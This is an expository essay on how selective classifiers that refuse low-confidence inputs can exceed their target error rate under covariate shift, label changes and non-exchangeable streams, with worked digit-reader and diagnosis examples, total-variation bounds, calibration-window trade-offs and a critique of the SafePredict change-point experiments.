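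Refusals absorb part of the shift, since hard images tend to get low scores. Suppose the system accepts every easy image and half of the hard ones, and two thirds of the incoming images are easy. The accepted images are then 80% easy, as in the example. Now suppose the share of hard images among the incoming ones doubles, from one third to two thirds. The acceptance rate falls from 83% to 67%, so the change is visible in the scores. But the system still accepts half of the hard images, and there are now twice as many of them and half as many easy ones. The accepted images are now 50% easy, and their error rate is 11%.

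A different threshold might still meet the target. Liu and colleagues define a frontier as the largest share of inputs that a system could answer under Q without exceeding the target. For the half-easy, half-hard images that the old threshold accepts, that share is 62.5%, which consists of all the easy images and one hard image for every four easy ones. To reach it, the user would need a score that separates the easy images from the hard ones and a new threshold chosen for Q.

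Reweighting gives a general test for whether a covariate shift does harm. Aldirawi and colleagues use a standard identity by which the average loss under Q equals the average loss under P after weighting each example by how much more common it is under Q. Applied to the accepted images, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the easy ones and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the hard ones, and the weighted average is

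0.8 × 0.625 × 1% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 21% = 11%.

These weights always average 1 under P, so the change in the accepted error rate equals the covariance, among inputs accepted under P, between an input's weight and its error probability. The error rate rises when the inputs that become more common tend to have higher error probabilities, regardless of how different the new images look.

The system itself can also cause a shift. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, arrange thresholds in a hierarchy. The system first applies the threshold for the narrowest group a question belongs to, and if it refuses to answer, it tries the threshold for a broader group. It tends to answer the easy questions at the narrow thresholds, so the questions that reach the broader threshold are harder than those in the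 full group. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each threshold only on the questions left over from the narrower ones. A post office would create the same problem if it calibrated the forest on all its mail and then put a separate digit reader in front of it to handle the legible envelopes.

### Low error on average and low error for every input

A stricter rule, which accepts an input only if that input's own error probability is at most ε, would keep the error rate among accepted predictions at or below ε under every covariate shift. This is because an average of numbers that are all at most ε is also at most ε, whatever weights Q gives them. With a target of 5%, this rule would refuse all the hard images in the example and get 1% of its answers wrong under any mix. Chow's rule, which uses the true probabilities, works this way. It would still lose the guarantee if the labelling changed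 and it kept using the probabilities for P.

Real scores do not give the error probability of each input, even when they are well calibrated. Rabanser and Papernot call a score perfectly calibrated if, among all inputs with score t, the prediction is right with probability t. That probability is an average under one distribution. Suppose that every accepted image, easy or hard, has a score of 0.95. Under P, 80% of these images are easy, and the forest is right on 99% of the easy images and 79% of the hard ones. This averages to exactly 95%, so the score is perfectly calibrated. After the shift to half easy and half hard images, the forest is right on only 89% of the images with a score of 0.95.

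In this version, the shift changes the error rate at a given score, although each image's own error probability stays the same. If the hard images had lower scores than the easy ones, the same shift would instead change the mix of scores. The accepted error rate is 11% in both cases. So a covariate shift can affect both sums in the decomposition, while a labelling change affects only the first.

Recalibrating the score on data from P does not remove the problem. Rabanser and Papernot point out that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the accepted set the same at any given acceptance rate. The system therefore gives the same answers and makes the same errors under Q as well.

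A score that gave the same value to fewer inputs with different error probabilities would help. Multicalibration, which Rabanser and Papernot discuss, requires a score to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. They describe checking for it by training a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the confidence score does, then inputs with the same score have different error probabilities. In the example, a second model that could tell hard images from easy ones would reveal the problem before any shift occurred. But it could only reveal differences that show up in data from P.

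Even with a multicalibrated score, if the threshold limits only the average error, a shift towards borderline scores can push the error rate above the target, as in the digit example. To prevent this, the threshold has to be high enough that the error probability is within the target at every accepted score. In the example, that means refusing all predictions with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, including the 135 that are right.

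A cruder solution is to choose a separate threshold for each known group. If the error rate among accepted predictions is at most 5% for easy images and at most 5% for hard ones, it is at most 5% for any mix of the two. The user must know which group each image belongs to, and the distribution of images within each group must stay the same. Each group also needs enough data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection with laser scanners, notes that guarantees per subset become uninformative when a subset contains few data points. A single threshold for all groups doesn't give the same protection. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of groups in a test with language models, the error rate under a single certified threshold exceeded the limit for some group in up to 47% of trials.

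### Unfamiliar inputs and changed class frequencies

Reweighting assumes that every kind of input that occurs under Q also occurs under P. Liu and colleagues include this assumption in their analysis by capping the weights. An input that never occurs under P would need an infinite weight, and its error probability cannot be estimated from any amount of calibration data.

Suppose that the post office starts handling foreign postcodes, and 5% of the images now show letters. The forest can only predict digits, so every prediction it makes for a letter is wrong. Each tree sends any image to a leaf and returns the proportion of each digit among the training images there, so a B can easily get a high score as an 8. If all the letters score below 0.5, the system refuses them and the error rate among accepted predictions stays at 7.5%. If they all score above 0.5, the rate rises to 12.7%. The calibration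 data contain no letters, so the user can't tell from them which will happen. This general kind of overconfidence is common, and Rabanser and Papernot describe selective classifiers under input shift as "over-confidently wrong".

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies the same difficulty in systems that learn to act by imitating an expert. Its example is a self-driving car that meets a blizzard after training only on dry, sunny roads. If the test situations never occur in training, even infinite training data cannot determine what the expert would do in them. The method uses unlabelled recordings of the expert in the new environment to pick a small set of policies that all match the training demonstrations. The system stops as soon as one of these policies disagrees with the policy in use, rather than when a confidence score is low. Policies that agree on every familiar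 situation may well differ in an unfamiliar one, so disagreement can reveal uncertainty that a single policy's confidence does not show.

The basic version of the method assumes that the expert follows the same rule in both environments, which rules out a labelling change. Goel and colleagues also consider experts who behave differently in the two environments, but the guarantee weakens as the difference grows. Unlabelled data can show that inputs are new, but not that familiar inputs now have different labels.

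A change in class frequencies falls between the two pure cases. Suppose a diagnostic system accepts ill and healthy patients at the same rate, and is wrong about 20% of the ill patients it accepts and 2% of the healthy ones. If 100 out of 1,000 accepted patients are ill, it makes 20 + 18 = 38 errors, a rate of 3.8%. During an outbreak, 300 of the 1,000 are ill. Ill and healthy patients each look the same as before, but the system now makes 60 + 14 = 74 errors, a rate of 7.4%, so it no longer meets a 5% target.

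The outbreak changes the inputs, because more patients have symptoms, and it changes the relation of label to input, because a patient with given symptoms is more likely to be ill. Of the patients the system classifies as healthy, 2.2% were ill before the outbreak and 8.0% are ill during it. Of those it classifies as ill, the share who are actually healthy falls from 18.4% to 5.5%. The system gives the same answer and score for the same symptoms before and during the outbreak, but the chance that the answer is wrong changes.

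### Changes that leave the error rate alone or lower it

All of these changes break exchangeability, but so do many that cause no excess error. Covariate shift causes none whenever the covariance between weight and error probability is zero or negative. If the accepted images go from 80% easy to 95% easy, the accepted error rate falls from 5% to 2%. If the post office adds a town whose handwriting looks quite different but is just as easy for the forest to classify, the rate stays at 5%.

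A shift towards easier inputs makes the system refuse images that it could have answered within the target error rate, because a threshold that suits difficult mail is too strict for legible mail. The user gets fewer errors than expected but does unnecessary work on the refused images.

Changes among the refused inputs do not affect the accepted error rate as long as the system still refuses them. Scrambling the labels of every image that scores below 0.5, for example, would not change the errors the forest makes in its answers. If more illegible mail arrives and all of it scores below 0.5, the acceptance rate falls but the accepted error rate stays the same.

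Even a change in labelling can lower the error rate among accepted predictions. Suppose one clerk mislabelled some of the calibration images at random, and a more careful clerk labels the later mail. Some of the forest's correct predictions counted as errors during calibration, so the threshold is likely to be stricter than necessary. The error rate measured against the careful clerk's labels will probably be lower than the one the user saw when choosing the threshold.

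Mail that arrives in bundles from the same sender is not exchangeable either, but the bundling doesn't necessarily raise the error rate. If the user set the threshold on separate, independent data, the expected loss on each new image is the same as with shuffled mail. Errors come in clusters, so the error rate varies more from day to day, but its long-run average is the same.

A cautious threshold can also keep the error rate within the target after some harmful changes. At the certified threshold of 0.7, the error rate is 3% and the target is 8%, so a moderate shift towards harder images could double the error rate without exceeding the target. The certificate does not guarantee this, since it applies only to P. Relabelling all ten digits raises the error rate from 3% to at least 97%, far above the target.

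The overall error rate can also fall while one kind of answer becomes less reliable. Suppose the outbreak ends and only 20 of the 1,000 accepted patients are ill. The diagnostic system now makes about 24 errors, a rate of 2.4%, which is below the original 3.8%. But it calls about 36 patients ill, and roughly 20 of them are healthy. More than half of the positive diagnoses are therefore wrong, even though the overall error rate meets the 5% target.

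## How large the excess error can be and how long it lasts

Kocak and colleagues left open how close to exchangeable the data must be. The total variation distance, which makes this question precise, is the largest difference d between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q assign to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no examples in common. If d = 0.04, the probability of any event, including a wrong answer from the system, is at most 4 percentage points higher under Q than under P.

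### A bound for a fixed threshold

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove that replacing P with Q changes the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 by at most d. The loss that Angelopoulos uses for refusal is such a quantity. Let r be the accepted error rate under P, and put r in place of ε in that loss. The average loss under P is then exactly r, so under Q it is at most r + d:

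Pr_Q(wrong and accepted) − r · Pr_Q(accepted) + r ≤ r + d.

Cancelling r and dividing by the acceptance rate under Q gives

accepted error rate under Q ≤ accepted error rate under P + d / (acceptance rate under Q).

With d = 0.04, the error rate can rise by at most 4 points if the system answers everything, 8 points if it answers half of its inputs, and 40 points if it answers a tenth. Suppose the system answers 500 of 1,000 images and gets 20 wrong, a rate of 4%. If 40 of the images it used to classify correctly now have new labels, it gets 60 wrong, a rate of 12%, which is the full 8-point rise. Only 4% of all images have changed, but the system answers all of them. The error rate can therefore rise more in a selective system than in one that always answers, because the same amount of change can fall on fewer answers.

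The acceptance rate under P can replace the one under Q in the bound. Wrong answers gain at most d in probability and right answers lose at most d, so the worst outcome is that right answers with a total probability of d become wrong, which leaves the acceptance rate as it was. A user can therefore work out before deployment how large a change a threshold can withstand. The error rate stays within the target as long as

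d ≤ (ε − r) · (acceptance rate under P).

For the digit reader with a target of 8%, this limit is 0.005 × 0.88 = 0.0044 at the threshold 0.5 and 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 at 0.7. Relabelling five images in a thousand could push the error rate over the target at the lower threshold, but it would take thirty-six at the higher one. Raising the threshold further may not help, because if only 10% of the images were accepted, the limit would be just d = 0.008 even with no errors among them.

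The bound can be close to the actual error rate or far above it. When letters make up 5% of the post office's images, d is 0.05, because letters never occurred before. If the forest gives all of them high scores, the bound is 13.1% and the actual error rate is 12.7%. If it gives them all low scores, d is still 0.05 but the error rate stays at 7.5%. In the earlier example where hard images rose from one third to two thirds of incoming images, d is 0.33. The bound is 45%, even with the more favourable of the two acceptance rates, while the actual rate was 11%. The gap is large because the bound allows for a change that turns right answers into certain errors, whereas a hard image has only a 21% chance of a wrong answer.

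Measuring the distance only between how often the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or refuses can give a tighter bound. In the easy-and-hard example, the distance measured this way is 0.20, and the bound falls to 29%. If new handwriting is just as easy to read as the old, the distance could be 1 when measured on the images and 0 when measured on these outcomes.

Unlabelled data give a lower bound on d, because the refusal rate cannot change by more than d. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) uses this fact to carry a rejection rate over from P to Q. If the acceptance rate drops from 88% to 80%, for example, d is at least 0.08. A steady acceptance rate does not rule out a shift, since a change in labelling does not affect it.

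### Swapping two data points

So far all the calibration data have come from P. In a long stream some of them may come from after the change, or the distribution may drift a little with each example. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound for such cases. Write Z for the list of n calibration examples followed by the new one, and Zⁱ for the same list after swapping example i with the new one. The user gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data, and the new example has weight 1. After division by the total, the weights are w̃ᵢ. For a conformal predictor that uses these weights,

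lost coverage ≤ Σ (i = 1 to n) w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ),

where d(Z, Zⁱ) is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. "Coverage" here has its conformal sense. With exchangeable data, a swap changes nothing, every distance is zero, and the usual guarantee returns whatever the weights.

For independent examples, the distance between the lists follows from the distance dᵢ between example i and the new one:

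d(Z, Zⁱ) ≤ 2dᵢ − dᵢ².

The factor of 2 appears because a swap affects two positions in the list. If all the calibration data come from P, the new example comes from Q and d = 0.04, the loss is bounded by about 7.8 points. A direct argument lowers this bound to 4 points, because replacing the new example with one drawn from P makes the list exchangeable and changes no probability by more than 0.04.

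The swap bound is more useful when the whole list is far from exchangeable but any two examples are alike. Barber and colleagues give a case in which the label is a coin toss whose chance of a 1 alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. If the chances are 51% and 49%, the distributions of any two examples are at most 0.02 apart, and coverage falls by at most 4 points however long the list is. But in a long enough list the alternation is almost certain to be detectable, so the list as a whole is at a distance of nearly 1 from every exchangeable one. For this kind of guarantee, "approximately exchangeable" should therefore mean that swapping the new example with an old one would be hard to notice, even if the full list has a conspicuous order.

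Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, point out that this measure can be large for a strongly dependent series even if conformal prediction works well on it, because moving one point can change the joint distribution a lot. Their "switch coefficient" compares two shortened lists. Both omit a block of entries and otherwise keep long runs of neighbours together, but one ends with the newest point and the other with an earlier one. If the series is stationary (its distribution doesn't change over time) and distant points are nearly independent, the two lists have similar distributions. In their simulation with noise that persisted for t steps, the loss of coverage seemed to grow in proportion to t/n, and their theory confirms this for a wide class of series. So bundles of mail from the same sender should reduce coverage only slightly if the calibration data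 contain many bundles. After a change point the series is no longer stationary, and omitting a block of entries does not make P resemble Q.

These results concern prediction sets, where enlarging a set can never turn a hit into a miss. Farinhas and colleagues extend the bound of Barber and colleagues to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The accepted error rate can increase with caution, so their theorem does not cover refusal. Their result on averages under P and Q does not need this condition, which is why it could be used for a fixed threshold. Yu and Liu also say that existing results without exchangeability cover only non-selective problems, and they leave the selective case to future work.

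For equally weighted calibration data, Angelopoulos's stability argument fills much of this gap. Exchangeability served there only to equate the expected loss on the new image with the average held-out loss. Holding out image i amounts to swapping it with the new image, so without exchangeability the two sides can differ by at most the average swap distance, D. The bound on the expected loss then grows from ε + β to ε + β + D. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives

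accepted error rate ≤ ε + (β + D) / Pr(accepted).

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) notes that D cannot be calculated before the labels arrive, and that estimating it from unlabelled data requires assuming that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. That assumption excludes the labelling changes that do the most damage. The bounds show how much a change of a given size can raise the error rate, and they can guide the choice of a safety margin, but they guarantee an error rate only when a limit on the size of the change is already known.

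### The average over all answers and the current error rate

If nobody retrains the model or resets the threshold, the excess error lasts as long as the new distribution does. The user may not notice it for some time, because a common way to report performance is to divide all errors so far by all answers so far, including those from before the change.

Suppose a system with a target error rate of 8% has given 5,000 answers, 4% of them wrong. The labels then change, and 90% of its answers after that are wrong. Before the change, the system made 200 errors, 200 fewer than the 400 its target allowed. Each new answer adds 0.9 errors on average and raises the allowance by 0.08, so the margin shrinks by 0.82. The pooled error rate therefore reaches 8% only after 200/0.82, or about 244, more answers, of which about 220 are wrong.

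| Answers since the change | Error rate over all answers | Error rate over the last 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 24 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 5.7% | 21.2% |
| 244 | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| 500 | 11.8% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 | 18.3% | 90.0% |

In general, if the first N answers have an error rate r below the target ε, and the rate then rises to r′ above ε, the pooled average reaches the target after N(ε − r)/(r′ − ε) more answers. The delay grows with N. With 50,000 earlier answers instead of 5,000, it would be about 2,439 answers, nearly 2,200 of them wrong. The delay is also longer when the change is milder. If the error rate rises from 4% to 11% instead of 90% after the same 5,000 answers, the pooled average takes about 6,667 more answers to reach 8%.

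The pooled average is just as slow to reflect a repair. Suppose someone fixes the system after 1,000 answers at the higher error rate, and the rate returns to 4%. At the time of the repair, the system has made 1,100 errors in 6,000 answers, which is 620 more than the 8% target allows. Each new answer reduces that excess by 0.04 on average, so the pooled average takes another 15,500 answers to fall to 8%, even though the current error rate is half the target throughout. An average over only the last 500 answers would be back within the target 477 answers after the repair.

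All these counts are of answers. The 244 answers correspond to 277 images at an acceptance rate of 88% and to 2,440 images at 10%.

*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) distinguishes the running average, taken since monitoring began, from the rolling average, taken over recent periods only. It notes that the probability of a miss may be close to one at the moment of a shift. A guarantee on the running average can still hold, because a long good record can offset many errors in a row. The paper considers rolling windows of fixed length and windows that grow with the stream, either as a fixed fraction of its length or as a power of it. In the example above, the error rate over the latest half of all answers would reach 8% after about 120 further answers. It would take 28 with a window whose length is the 3/4 power of the number of answers, and 24 with a fixed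 window of 500.

A window of 100 would take only five, but is more likely to give a false alarm. With a true error rate of 4%, a window of 100 contains nine or more errors about 2% of the time, so formal tests for a change have to allow for chance.

### How quickly old data lose their weight

The same arithmetic applies to a system that keeps recalibrating its threshold, because calibration also averages over past data. The user can weight all past examples equally, use a sliding window of the most recent ones, or use all of them with weights that decay with age. Barber and colleagues weight an example by ρ^a, where a is its age in steps, and set ρ = 0.99 in their experiments. If the distribution last changed k steps ago, data from before the change hold at most ρ^k of the total weight, so prediction sets lose at most ρ^k in coverage.

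The table shows the share of the calibration weight still on data from before the change, assuming 5,000 such examples. The next part explains why a window of 200 makes the comparison fair.

| Steps since the change | All past data | Window of 200 | Decay of 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.8% | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% | 37% |
| 200 | 96% | 0% | 13% |
| 300 | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

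These shares can be converted into delays, measured in accepted examples, by assuming that each accepted example is labeled immediately. Late labels would make the delays longer. If the error rate at the current threshold jumps from 4% to 90%, the threshold stops looking acceptable when new examples hold 4.7% of the weight, which takes 244 examples with all past data, 10 with the window and 5 with decaying weights. If the error rate rises only to 11%, new examples need 57% of the weight, which takes 6,667, 115 and 85 examples, respectively.

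Raising the threshold does not help with the larger change, where a random permutation relabels the digits, because the expected error rate is then 90% at every threshold. A higher threshold that made no errors on the old data may still look acceptable for a while, but its expected error rate on the calibration data exceeds 8% once new examples hold 8.9% of the weight. That takes 488 new examples with all past data, 18 with the window and 10 with decaying weights. From then on the system refuses nearly everything, apart from a few answers that get through because of a lucky sample. It gives few wrong answers, but it is useless until someone retrains the forest.

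After the forest is retrained, the threshold is instead stricter than necessary if the calibration data still contain errors that the previous forest made. Barber and colleagues saw the same effect in prediction intervals, which stayed too wide for some time after a model had adapted to a new distribution.

They also tested decaying weights on real data, predicting electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a target of 90%, the ordinary conformal method covered the true value 85.2% of the time and the weighted one 89.0%. Weighting widened the average interval from 0.565 to 0.606. When they shuffled the same data, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, so its shortfall on the original series came from the order of the data.

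Choosing the decay rate ρ requires a guess about how fast the data distribution changes. If each step moves the distribution by at most η in total variation distance, Barber and colleagues show that coverage falls by at most 2η/(1 − ρ). For η = 0.0001, this limit is 2 percentage points with ρ = 0.99 and 20 with ρ = 0.999. Minimising the bound alone would shrink the weights until the calibration data were ignored, and the prediction set would then have to contain every possible label. Farinhas and colleagues therefore add a term that favours spreading the weight evenly. When the distance from the current distribution grows steadily with a data point's age, the best weights under their criterion shrink by a constant factor per step. This supports the decaying scheme but does not determine the factor.

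Several methods learn the weights from data instead. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (Lee, Xu and Xie, 2024) gives more weight to past stretches of prediction errors that resemble the latest one. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a few unlabelled examples from the new distribution. But when the weights are learned, the bound of Barber and colleagues requires distances conditional on those weights, and *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) points out that these distances cannot be computed from a single stream.

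### The cost in calibration data

Giving old data less weight leaves less data to calibrate on. A standard measure of what remains is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With equal weights, it equals the number of examples. With a decay factor of ρ in a long stream, it approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), or 199 for ρ = 0.99, however many examples the user has collected, which is why the table used a window of 200. With ρ = 0.999, the effective size rises to 1,999, but the old data's share then takes almost 3,000 steps to fall to 5%, instead of 300.

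Studies of calibration windows show the same trade-off. In simulations for *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), coverage strayed from its target when windows were short, while long windows included outdated data and made the intervals too wide. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) calibrates on the m most recent prediction errors and derives guidance on choosing m. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use the data to choose the window length when estimating a model's current error.

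The sample is even smaller for refusal, because only accepted examples count toward the accepted error rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the accepted examples at a fixed threshold. With 1,000 accepted examples, the observed error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, and with 100 it is within 13.6 points. An effective sample of 199 images contains about 100 accepted images at an acceptance rate of 50%, and about 20 at a rate of 10%.

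A certificate can need more than that. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of refusal in image classification, calculates that certifying a 5% target takes at least 171 accepted calibration examples without a single error, given the number of rules it compares. With 250 calibration images, its confidence-only rules accepted 178 without error, which put the upper bound on their error rate at 4.80%, just under the target. To hold 171 accepted examples, a window needs 342 images at an acceptance rate of 50% and 1,710 at a rate of 10%. After a change point, the certificate is not valid for the new distribution until that many new images have replaced the old data in the window.

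The effect of chance is harder to calculate when the weights decay, because an effective sample of 199 does not behave exactly like 199 equally weighted examples. An earlier version of *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* treated the two as equivalent, which gave an allowance for chance of 0.07 at an effective size of 300 and 90% confidence. The revised paper reports that the proof was invalid and corrects the allowance to 0.13.

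Weights can also depend on the input instead of its age, as in the reweighting for covariate shift. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) uses such weights to control the risk of the accepted predictions, which the age-based results do not do. The earlier weights of 0.625 for easy images and 2.5 for hard ones reduce 1,000 accepted calibration images to an effective sample size of 640. Aldirawi and colleagues note that a larger ratio between the two distributions may require a larger calibration sample. This correction works on old data, so the user does not have to wait for new labels, but it requires good estimates of the weights and fails if the labelling has also changed.

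## Experiments with artificial change points

Kocak and colleagues themselves ran the most direct test of the claim, in two forms. The 2017 version of *SafePredict* uses random forests and a single change point. The revised version, published in a journal in February 2021, uses neural networks and several change points. In every run, the researchers changed the labels partway through a shuffled stream of 10,000 examples from a public dataset.

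| | 2017 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST, plus six datasets in a supplement | MNIST, IMDB film reviews, Reuters news articles |
| Base predictor | Random forest | Neural networks |
| Label changes | Once, after example 5,000 | After every 2,000 examples |
| Target error rate | 8% for MNIST, 7% to 25% for the others | 5% |
| Retraining | Every 100 examples | Every 200 examples, on all past data |
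| Data for the threshold | All past examples, by cross-validation | The latest 200 examples |

Each change applied a random permutation to the labels of all later examples. The IMDB task has two labels, positive and negative, so each change there swapped them.

### Errors before and after the changes

In the 2017 version, Kocak and colleagues report that the confidence-based system failed to keep its error rate below the target after image 5,000. In *Supplementary Material*, Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues repeated the experiment on six datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive of machine-learning data, and drew the same conclusions from all six. The tasks included recognising printed letters, identifying vehicles from wireless sensors and finding coding sections of RNA.

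In the revised version, Kocak and colleagues report that the confidence-based system missed the 5% target on all three datasets. SafePredict, which decides when to refuse based only on past errors, met the target on MNIST and IMDB by refusing more often.

Neither version gives a number for the excess error. The results are in plots, and the captions describe the curves without stating their values. The published code for the random-forest experiment, a notebook called *Experiments on Real Data*, does not give the number either, because its saved output comes from a run that stopped before the first prediction. The code does show how the team calculated the curves, and that method limits what anyone can conclude from them.

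### Reading the running averages

Each curve is a running average over all answers since the start, so it reacts slowly to a change and even more slowly to a repair, as calculated earlier.

In the MNIST experiment, the system makes its first prediction on image 101. Suppose it answers all 4,900 images up to the change point and gets 8% of them wrong, then answers all the later ones and gets 90% of those wrong. Its running error rate is 9.6% after 100 more answers and 21.9% after 1,000. It reaches 30%, the top of the notebook's plot, only after about 1,800. The plotted error rate can therefore rise slowly past the target even while the system is getting 90% of new images wrong.

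A recovery would be just as hard to see. If the system had recovered after those 1,000 bad answers and got only 4% of the last 4,000 images wrong, the running average at image 10,000 would still be 14.7%, almost twice the target. The plots can show that the system failed, but they don't reliably show how badly or for how long.

### Why retraining did not repair the system

The system kept retraining and resetting its threshold, and it received the true label of each example immediately, even when it had refused to answer. One might therefore expect it to recover.

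Retraining could do little because it used all the past data. In the 2017 version, the forest had seen 5,000 images with the old labels before the change, and the stream ended before the new labels could outnumber them. A forest that mostly follows the more common label for a given shape would have kept predicting the old digits. In the revised version's MNIST experiment, each new permutation of the labels lasted only 2,000 images, so none outnumbered the original labels either.

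In the IMDB stream, two swaps restore the original labels, so the first, third and fifth blocks of 2,000 reviews share one labelling, and the second and fourth share the opposite one. At every retraining, the original labelling is at least as common in the past data as the swapped one. The network's error rate should therefore be high in the second and fourth blocks and fall again in the third and fifth, which would mean that only two of the four change points raised it.

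The threshold in the 2017 version was also slow to respond, partly because the code computes it in a way that the paper doesn't mention. The paper describes a single lowest threshold, but the code in *Experiments on Real Data* splits the past into three consecutive blocks, finds a threshold for each block with a forest trained on the other two, and averages the three thresholds.

At image 6,000, for example, the last block contains 1,000 images with old labels and 1,000 with new ones, but the forest tested on it was trained only on old labels. It gets about half of the block wrong, so the threshold for this block is at or near 1, which means refusing almost everything. The other two blocks contain only old labels, and the forests tested on them were trained on three old labels for every new one. These forests still get most of the images right, so the thresholds for their blocks stay low.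 If both are 0.2, the average of the three thresholds is about 0.47, and the system probably keeps giving the old digits for many images.

The revised version uses a window of the latest 200 examples, which reacts much faster. The system updates its threshold every 200 examples and the distribution changes every 2,000, so every change falls immediately after an update. The system therefore handles examples 2,001 to 2,200 with a threshold chosen entirely from labels that predate the change. The next threshold is based entirely on those 200 examples, on which the MNIST network is wrong about 90% of the time, so the system should then refuse nearly everything. But the errors on those 200 images can keep the running error rate high long afterward. Suppose the system had answered 1,500 images with 75 errors and then answers 160 of the next 200 with 144 errors. Its running error rate rises from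 5% to 13.2%, and it would need 2,720 correct answers in a row to return to 5%, but the next change comes after only 1,800 more images.

### Weaknesses of the test

A random permutation of the labels is about as severe as a change can be. The permutation saved in the notebook relabels every digit except 2, so the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the change is about 0.9. The invented digit reader with a threshold of 0.5 could withstand a distance of 0.0044, roughly 200 times less. Kocak and colleagues tried no small or gradual change, so their experiments don't show how close to exchangeable the data must be.

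The severity of the change also depends on which permutation is drawn. The notebook does not exclude the permutation that leaves every label unchanged, which has a probability of one half when there are two labels. Three of the six datasets in the supplement have two labels. Kocak and colleagues report the same failure on all of them, so the plotted runs presumably swapped the labels. They describe no repeated runs with different permutations.

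The target error rate in the 2017 version raises a different problem. The team set it at about 8%, which was the error rate of a forest trained on 2,500 images that the experiment did not use and tested, without refusals, on the remaining unused images. From image 3,750 onwards, each forest in the cross-validation had trained on more than 2,500 images, so it would usually have met the target without refusing anything. In that case the code sets the threshold to 0, so the system was probably answering nearly every image when the labels changed. A stricter target would have reduced the number of wrong answers after the change, but not their expected share of the answers given.

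The baseline is a plug-in threshold, which can miss its target even on exchangeable data. Kocak, in *Reliable Online Prediction with Refuse Option*, the slides for his dissertation defence, states a bound for this kind of threshold. If l is the number of calibration examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

accepted error rate ≤ ε + √( ln(l/δ) / (2l) ) / (acceptance rate).

With 200 calibration examples and δ = 10%, the added term is 13.8 percentage points if the system answers everything and 27.6 points if it answers half. With a target of 5%, the bound therefore allows an error rate of 18.8% or more even when nothing has changed. Chance deviations should partly cancel out over many updates, since Angelopoulos proved that the plug-in rule stays close to its target on average when it is stable. A large and lasting excess would still suggest that the label changes caused it, but without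 numbers a reader cannot tell how large the excess was.

The label changes alone can't explain the failure on Reuters. The network's error rate never came down to 5%, even before the labels first changed. A threshold can still meet the target with a weak network, but the 200-example window then contains few accepted answers. If it contains 100, a threshold passes with four or fewer errors, and one with a true error rate of 8% has a 9% chance of passing. The search tries many thresholds, so some bad ones are likely to pass.

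A control would have settled much of this. The team could have run the same stream with its labels unchanged, and could have compared the system that kept updating its predictor and threshold with one that kept both fixed. Neither version reports results for the confidence-based system under either condition. The closest thing to a control is the first half of the 2017 stream, because the team places the failure specifically after the change point.

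Even so, the experiments show that regular retraining and recalibration on fresh labels are not enough to preserve the guarantee. The confidence-based system had both and still exceeded its error target, with forests and neural networks, on images, text and sensor data. Its failure on the first few images after a permutation follows from arithmetic, but the experiments were needed to show that the updates did not bring the average error back within the target by the end of the stream.

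### Later experiments with change points

Few people followed this up for some years. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) mentions only "first attempts" at refusal in online learning with drift, in which a fixed threshold brought no significant improvement. The later experiments with change points are mostly on related methods rather than refusal itself, but several have better controls.

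The most closely related paper is *CAP* (2024), which studies systems that select some inputs and give a prediction interval for each. It measures error as the share of reported intervals that miss the true value, so the denominator is the number of answers given, as in the accepted error rate. The experiments use simulated data and a target of 10%. One stream consists of independent draws from a single distribution. In a second, the formula that links the outcome to the inputs changes after step 200. In a third, the formula drifts slowly, and in a fourth, the noise is correlated over time. The non-adaptive version of the method met its target only on the independent draws, and *CAP* attributes its failures on the other streams to the loss of exchangeability. The Kocak experiments lack this comparison of the same method on streams with and without a change.

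*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports error rates with and without drift, for sets of answers instead of refusals. A language model from the Qwen family scores the options of ten-option questions, and a fixed threshold decides which options go into the set. The target is to omit the right option at most 10% of the time. Without drift, the sets omitted it 12.6% of the time. When the stream shifted to a concentration of philosophy questions, the rate rose to 48.6%. The average set also shrank from 8.63 options to 5.65, which made the answers look more precise even though more sets omitted the right option.

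Because the threshold was fixed, nearly all of that 36-point increase comes from the shift. This shift is also much milder than permuting the labels, since the questions keep their correct answers and only the mix of topics changes. A threshold that kept updating on the same scores missed only 10.7% of the time after the shift, but its sets averaged 8.89 of the ten options, so they ruled out very little.

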